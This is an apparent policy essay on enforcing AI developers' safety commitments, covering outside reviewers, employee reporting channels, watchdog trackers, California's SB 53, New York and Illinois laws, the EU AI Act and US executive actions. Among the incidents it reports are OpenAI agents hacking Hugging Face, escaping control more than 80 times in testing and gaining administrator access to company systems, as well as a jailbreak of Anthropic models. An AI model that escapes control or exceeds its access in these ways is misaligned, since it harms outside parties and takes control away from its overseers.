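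METR had recommended larger and better surveys, and other evidence that could reveal progress sooner. Anthropic's August report included a test of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. According to Zvi, an internal model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. This test is closer to the kind of evidence METR wanted, though Anthropic may have included it for other reasons.

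Reviewers can also help the public interpret redactions. METR (2026) had the unredacted text of the sabotage report and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a separate pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can then worry less about what was redacted. But METR often has to take a company's answers on trust, and would struggle to detect a deliberate attempt to mislead it. It had access to internal data when it examined Anthropic's research again in November 2026.

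### What employees can report

Employees may notice a broken promise long before a reviewer does. Under Anthropic's 2025 RSP, they could anonymously report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also interprets the policy and approves releases. The company now offers at least one other recipient, an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member.

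Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and protect the people who make them from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates that cover unconfirmed reports as well as confirmed ones, so executives can't keep a complaint from the board just by dismissing it. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

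OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework. Employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, except for some highly sensitive information. In the governance section of its framework, Google DeepMind mentions escalation procedures but no channel for staff to report violations.

If a company ignores a complaint, the employee may want to make it public. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company, could prevent this. Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to discourage current, former or prospective employees from publicly raising safety concerns. It also cannot forbid people from revealing that they have signed one. Otherwise, outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for approval.

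This promise does not cover confidentiality agreements, so an employee might be allowed to criticise a redaction but not to reveal the redacted text. Anthropic could also change the promise, whereas legal protection for whistleblowers would not depend on Anthropic's policy.

### Who tracks the policies from outside

Anyone can monitor a company's published policies without its permission. METR collects and compares them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the companies.

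Automated services can cover far more documents but are worse at filtering out trivial changes. ConductAtlas tracks 844 documents and offers same-day alerts. In July 2026, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) reported that OpenAI had updated its framework by replacing a reference to an article about teenagers and AI with one about long-running models. OpenAI had probably just changed a link to a recent article on the framework's web page. ConductAtlas correctly rated the change as minor, but a reader who saw only the alert might have thought that OpenAI had revised its policy.

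Automated services can also miss real changes. On another page, ConductAtlas shows no changes to Google DeepMind's framework in twelve months, although the company published version 3.1 in April 2026. The service may have started tracking the framework after that, or it may have monitored a web page while the changes were in a separate PDF.

| Tracker | What it is good at finding | What it may miss |
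|---|---|---|
| METR's policy comparisons | Differences between companies' promises | Edits made since the last comparison |
| The Midas Project | Edits to public documents, including unannounced ones | Changes in practice that leave the text alone |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Broad differences between companies | A single deleted promise |
| ConductAtlas | Changes of wording on the pages it monitors | Whether a change matters, and edits in files it doesn't monitor |

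An overall grade can hide a serious change. For example, SaferAI's total scores would not show that a company had deleted its promise to halt development. An index is more useful for tracking promises if it publishes a score for each one and explains any changes.

Trackers that rely on public documents can't detect when a developer reinterprets a commitment without changing its wording. For example, Anthropic's duty to publish a separate analysis of an internal model depends on whether the risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones. If its executives started to require a larger increase in risk before calling it significant, the archived policy would look the same. An employee or a reviewer with access to the decision might notice, especially if Anthropic had kept a record of how it applied the word to earlier models.

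## Making a developer's own policy enforceable by law

A watchdog group can show that a developer has broken its safety policy, but it can't impose a penalty. A state can if the law requires the developer to follow that policy. California created this requirement with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

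In California, each large developer writes its own safety rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. The state does not specify how safe a model must be.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to large frontier developers, which are companies above the law's compute and revenue thresholds. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come about in one of several ways, which include help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's control.

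The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights, and risks from models used internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company that seldom uses outside assessors could probably meet the requirement on outside assessments by explaining when it uses them.

The law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework. If the framework promises a test for biological weapons risk before every release and the developer skips the test, the state can sue, and it only has to show that the developer made the promise and didn't keep it. It doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

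A developer can still change the promise. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice. Suppose a framework requires a three-month safety study before release. On 1 March the company deletes the requirement, on 2 March it launches a model, and on 31 March it publishes the new framework with its reasons. The 30-day rule seems to allow this. The state could reply that the published version still bound the company on 2 March, because the law requires developers to comply with a framework that they publish. Even if a court agreed, the company could have avoided the problem by publishing the new text on 1 March, so the rule makes it illegal to hide a change but barely delays a company willing to disclose it.

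The law also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The good-faith exemption covers only the company's statements. If executives announce that the company ran every promised test, and they reasonably believed it, the announcement may be exempt even if it is wrong. But the company still failed to comply with its framework by not running every test, and the law has no good-faith exemption for that failure.

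Developers must also produce some of the evidence an investigator would need. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to summarise the risk assessments done under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of models in internal use, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries. If the company redacts a document it has to publish, it must keep the full version for five years, so the state could later check whether the redactions hid a breach.

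### Who can report a breach safely

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the developer may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. The protection does not cover telling a journalist. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

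The standard of proof is fairly favourable to an employee who sues. They must show that their report more likely than not contributed to, for example, their dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53's protection is illusory because late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors lost protection, and an engineer without a safety role may not be covered. This criticism is somewhat overstated, because SB 53 leaves in place an older section of California's Labor Code that protects employees in general when they report violations of the law. Since ignoring a published framework is now a violation, an engineer who tells the attorney general that a developer skipped a test its framework requires can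 rely on the older section. Contractors remain unprotected, as do employees outside the safety team who report a serious danger that involves no legal violation.

### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, fails to publish a required document, misleads the public or doesn't report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

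The maximum penalty was once $10 million. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the cut among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, added the good-faith exemption, and made assessments of internal models confidential instead of public. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

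Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. At that rate, about $128,000 a minute, the company took in the equivalent of the maximum fine in just under eight minutes. Even the original $10 million maximum would have equaled only about 78 minutes of revenue.

The total could be higher because the limit applies to each violation, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company leaves four promised risk ratings out of each of its reports on three models, a court might find three violations or twelve, making the maximum $3 million or $12 million.

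Even a $12 million fine makes little difference in the earlier model of a developer's choice, where breaking the promise was worth $500 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine adds $2.4 million to the expected cost of a quiet reversal. A developer that cared only about the fine would violate its framework whenever an important launch depended on it.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York has opened registration for large developers under the RAISE Act, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents much faster than California requires. The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

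| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of critical incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or health is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

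New York's RAISE Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation, so its fines have much the same weakness as SB 53's. The Illinois audits are a bigger change. They start in 2028, two years earlier than audits would have started under California's abandoned draft.

An audit can uncover a breach that leaves no public trace, such as a company's failure to run an internal test it had promised. In the model, an audit raises the chance of discovery, which helps more than a slightly larger fine because discovery also brings other consequences, including lost trust and pressure for stricter laws. Developers generally sell the same AI models across the country, so an auditor's findings in Illinois could also give California officials a reason to investigate.

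The quality of an audit depends on who does it and what standard they apply. An auditor who wants the company's business next year has a reason to be lenient. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers who want compulsory audits are still learning what auditors do and what can go wrong.

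California has started to prepare for such audits. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, a state registry of AI auditors, and standards for the auditors' independence.

### Why vague wording pays

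The main weakness of SB 53 is that a precise promise exposes a developer to penalties that a vague one avoids. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will spend at least 20 working days testing each new model, while another promises "appropriate" external testing. If both give the experts five days, the first has broken the law, but the second can argue that five days was appropriate. The first developer's lawyers will probably advise it to remove the 20-day minimum from its policy.

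An early dispute about SB 53 concerned this sort of wording. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

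OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this.

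The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked this autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks". The same passage describes a user steering the model as it works, so this isn't quite a contradiction, but it shows that the term is open to interpretation. However, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group whose affiliate sponsored SB 53, did not find the framework ambiguous.

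OpenAI may have always meant the rule this way, but it explained the wording in the same document that announced the release, when it already knew which reading would allow the release. The Midas Project reasonably argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand. If courts accept clarifications published with a release, developers will have a reason to leave their frameworks ambiguous until a release depends on the interpretation.

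The law puts some limits on how vague a framework can be. A framework has to contain "documented technical and organizational protocols", so the attorney general could argue that a short statement of general intentions doesn't qualify. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026). Some customers and employees also prefer specific promises, but a company can make those in a blog post or a voluntary policy and leave them out of the framework that the state enforces.

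### Which document the law enforces

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, but the RSP is still voluntary. California may therefore be unable to enforce the RSP, which contains most of the commitments discussed so far.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Written to comply with the law |
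| What "catastrophic" covers | The most severe harms, "such as existential threats" | At a minimum, SB 53's definition, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Rule for changes | Publish by the effective date, after the board has consulted the Trust | Publish with a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Who can act on a breach | Mainly Anthropic's own board and staff | California's attorney general |

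The compliance framework must cover disasters too small to count as catastrophic under the RSP. But the RSP has a stricter rule for changes, and it contains Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain competitive situations. If the compliance framework doesn't repeat those promises, Anthropic could break them without breaching the framework.

A company can have good reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legally binding one. It may want to try out an ambitious idea without risking a penalty if the idea proves impractical, and if every voluntary promise became a legal duty, companies would make fewer of them. Separate documents also show the public which promises are voluntary. The danger is that a company gets credit for its ambitious policy while the law applies only to its cautious one.

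California may still have some power over the voluntary RSP. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title, and the RSP also consists of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that it counts as a framework. Anthropic would presumably answer that the law requires a single framework and that it has designated a different document.

The ban on misleading statements is probably more useful. It covers what a developer says about its "management of catastrophic risk", whichever document the statement concerns. If Anthropic announced that it had followed the RSP when it knew it hadn't, the announcement could be illegal even if the RSP were unenforceable. But Anthropic could avoid violating the ban by openly admitting that it had departed from the policy.

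OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, after the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, chemical and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. Each tier calls for different safeguards.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring this new document. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the safety reports for its next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, the danger that had become prominent after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

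OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

This allegation looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see whether a safety report contains a tier without having to interpret "long-range autonomy". If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the report, it may have broken the separate duty to summarise the results of its assessments. OpenAI could argue that its other ratings served the same purpose, but that wouldn't explain the missing assessment of loss of control. The case also shows why developers have an incentive to make vague promises, since the Midas Project could check OpenAI's promise only because it was so precise.

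### What the states have done

When the Midas Project made its first allegation, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Such refusals are normal, but they mean outsiders can't tell whether officials have dismissed a complaint or are still working on it.

Officials have acted more visibly on the Hugging Face hack. On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggesting that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to stop the kind of internal test that had led to the hack and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to preserve eleven categories of records, including its policies on safe testing and any concerns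 or complaints about safeguards. A company that destroys records after such a letter risks court penalties if the case goes to trial.

California opened its own formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while it failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

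The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. These older laws suit the case better in some ways. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The hack also fell outside SB 53's incident-reporting rules. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, partly because legislators narrowed the definition in 2025. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and greatly increases the risk of catastrophic harm.

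If Bonta wins, safety policies could become more binding even where SB 53 doesn't apply, because a company that advertises precautions and doesn't take them could be liable for misleading its customers. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and a court may reject them.

The investigation has already produced information that a fine alone would not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the case continues, the state can use discovery to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Internal messages could show whether managers knew they were breaking a policy, which is often the hardest thing for outsiders to establish.

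Publicity also hurts the company, because investors, business customers and legislators who never read a safety framework may notice a lawsuit by the state of California. The company's lawyers and executives have to spend time on the case, and a judge could impose restrictions that cost far more than $1 million.

But investigations can be slow, and companies can resist them. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Only the attorney general, an elected official, can sue for penalties under SB 53. That protects developers from many weak lawsuits, but it also means nobody can enforce the penalties if the attorney general lacks the staff or the political will.

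### Proposals to strengthen the law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

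The proposal would only partly close the gap that the Hugging Face hack revealed. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, so a model that attacked its own developer would not qualify. California's complaint alleges that this has happened too, and that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems. The proposal also would not change the fines or make frameworks less vague.

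Ziosi treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions and lets the government verify their claims. On this view, a precise framework that turns out to be wrong is still useful, because legislators learn from it. The Carnegie report recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Better evaluation would also help with enforcement, since the state can't easily challenge a company's claim that a model lacks some ability if it can't test the model.

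Eight days after the Carnegie report, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published more ambitious recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The legislature would have to pass these proposals. Baseline standards would address vague wording most directly, because a company couldn't escape them by rewriting its own framework. But officials would have to write standards for a technology that changes within months, and a poor standard would bind every developer at once.

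Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as Zvi, writes that one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a plan in the new legislation to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor who works there every day could notice a skipped test before the release, whereas an annual audit might find it months later.

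Smaller amendments would also help. The state could require each framework to name the test, the safeguards and the decision-maker for every threshold, which would make it harder for a developer to exploit an ambiguity when it wants to launch a model. It could also require developers to publish any loosening of their frameworks 30 days before it takes effect, instead of up to 30 days after. And the maximum fine could rise with revenue. A maximum of 1% of one quarter's revenue would have been $170 million for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, enough to matter in a launch decision.

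## Rules set by governments and how they are reversed

Under SB 53, California enforces a promise that the developer wrote and can rewrite. If a government writes the requirement itself, a developer that wants a weaker one has to persuade legislators or officials to change it. But governments also reverse their own rules, and they can drop some kinds within hours.

### Europe's AI Act and its Code of Practice

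The European Union's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It identifies these models mainly by their training compute. Developers must test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

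The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must write a framework that sets out risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and the criteria for judging a risk acceptable. It may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks meet those criteria. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for the same four risks.

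Developers therefore still choose their own criteria but must justify them, and relaxing the criteria does not remove the statutory duty to reduce systemic risk. A company that deleted a safeguard from its framework could be breaking the Act even if it followed the new text.

The Code also requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year, including whether they have followed them. When a signatory updates its framework, it must record what changed and why, and give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. California's rule seems to let the company in the earlier example, which deletes a three-month safety study on 1 March and launches a model the next day, wait until 31 March to publish the change. Under the Code, the AI Office would have the new text and the reasons about a week after the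 deletion, and would normally have a report on the model's risks by the launch. The public might learn less than in California, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while any other developer has to show that its own methods are adequate. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that withdrew its signature would lose a convenient way to prove compliance, but its duties would stay the same.

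According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. In the earlier model, breaking a promise was worth 500 million to the developer. With a 20% chance of discovery, the maximum European fine would add 300 million to the expected cost of a quiet reversal, compared with 2.4 million for twelve violations in California. The Commission may impose much less than the maximum.

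So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

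### How Europe can weaken its own rules

The Commission has to propose any change to the AI Act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree to it. They have already amended the Act once, through the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Lawmakers adopted it in time to postpone rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, that would have applied from August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the new start dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

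The Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, so it did not help frontier developers much. But it shows that if the main institutions agree, they can postpone parts of a statute by more than a year, and can do so within about nine months. The process was also visible, since companies and campaigners had months to argue about the proposal.

Some changes are easier to make. The Commission can alter the compute threshold unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months. The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code without a vote in Parliament.

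The Commission can also weaken the Act without amending it, by not enforcing it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. If the Commission stopped following up incidents, outsiders might not notice for a long time. The Act lets any person or company push back by filing a complaint, and lets people who work with AI developers use a confidential whistleblowing tool.

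### Two executive orders

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that included testing and reporting requirements for developers (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). President Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so the reversal was very open. It was also immediate, because he needed no vote or notice period. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to give the order's reporting duties a firmer legal basis, but had not finished it. A finished regulation might have lasted somewhat longer, since an agency usually has to consult the public before repealing one.

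Trump's own order on frontier models came on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) develops a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.
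- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short.

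Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticises the order for not defining a trusted partner or specifying how long trusted partners' early access lasts. The government and a developer could therefore, in principle, keep a model within a small group indefinitely. The order also cites no specific statute as its basis, and Just Security thinks courts would quickly block an attempt to turn it into a compulsory permit system without a statute.

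The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to the text. People familiar with a meeting about the framework said it did not include open-weight models but might later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The government could make that change, or weaken the framework, without outsiders finding out. An AI developer that did the same with its own safety framework could be breaking California law.

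### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a directive under export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

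Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company argued that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

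Anthropic restored access to Claude Mythos and Fable on 1 July, after 19 days. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls without having explained them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed something, officials decided they had been wrong, or the two sides made a deal. The department had little obligation to explain its decisions, because a 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for consulting the public and challenging an agency in court.

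The action also affected OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company that expects punishment may wait for the government's permission even if no law requires it.

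### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the one-page accord, companies are to have "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

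The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment | Can the public check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if someone names the auditor |
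| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Only if the company reports it |

The deadlines improve the accord because a missed date is easier to spot than a failure to act on a vague intention. But the commitments are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the audit is never completed.

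### Published rules and case-by-case decisions

Officials who decide case by case can act fast. The Commerce Department got two models taken offline in a day, while a new regulation often takes more than a year. Officials can also respond to dangers that the rules didn't foresee, and they can keep their tests secret so that developers don't train models to pass them. Even the Center for American Progress, which distrusts the Trump administration, accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

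Outsiders can check whether officials treat companies alike if the rules are published. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases of frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no standard to test the claim against. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, and imagines an administration secretly giving its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election. Some opponents of regulation also dislike the secrecy. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank says the administration seems destined to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor did.

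Published rules also give developers more reason to prepare. A company that knows which result will block a release can build the safeguards in advance. If it can't predict what officials will object to, it has more reason to stay on good terms with them than to invest in any particular safeguard.

The two approaches can be combined. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simpler screen based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the NSA's test as a foundation for later compulsory rules. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

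A temporary power of that kind seems the best of these options. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the developer written reasons within three days. The suspension would end after 30 days unless a court extended it. Anthropic's models would still have gone offline on 12 June, but by 15 June the company would have known what it had to fix or dispute.

### Attempts to override state laws

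The federal government can also cancel state rules, because a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a very long tax and spending bill that included a few pages that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order on federal preemption (overriding state law) that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June 2026 order as building on it. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the December order's effect depends on judges or Congress. The White House then proposed a national framework, which has no legal force, that would override state AI laws without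 creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

If Congress set a minimum standard for AI developers, California could keep SB 53 and add to it. If Congress instead set a maximum standard that only required developers to publish a framework, California's attorney general could no longer penalise a developer for failing to follow it. That law could also cancel the audits that Illinois plans for 2028.

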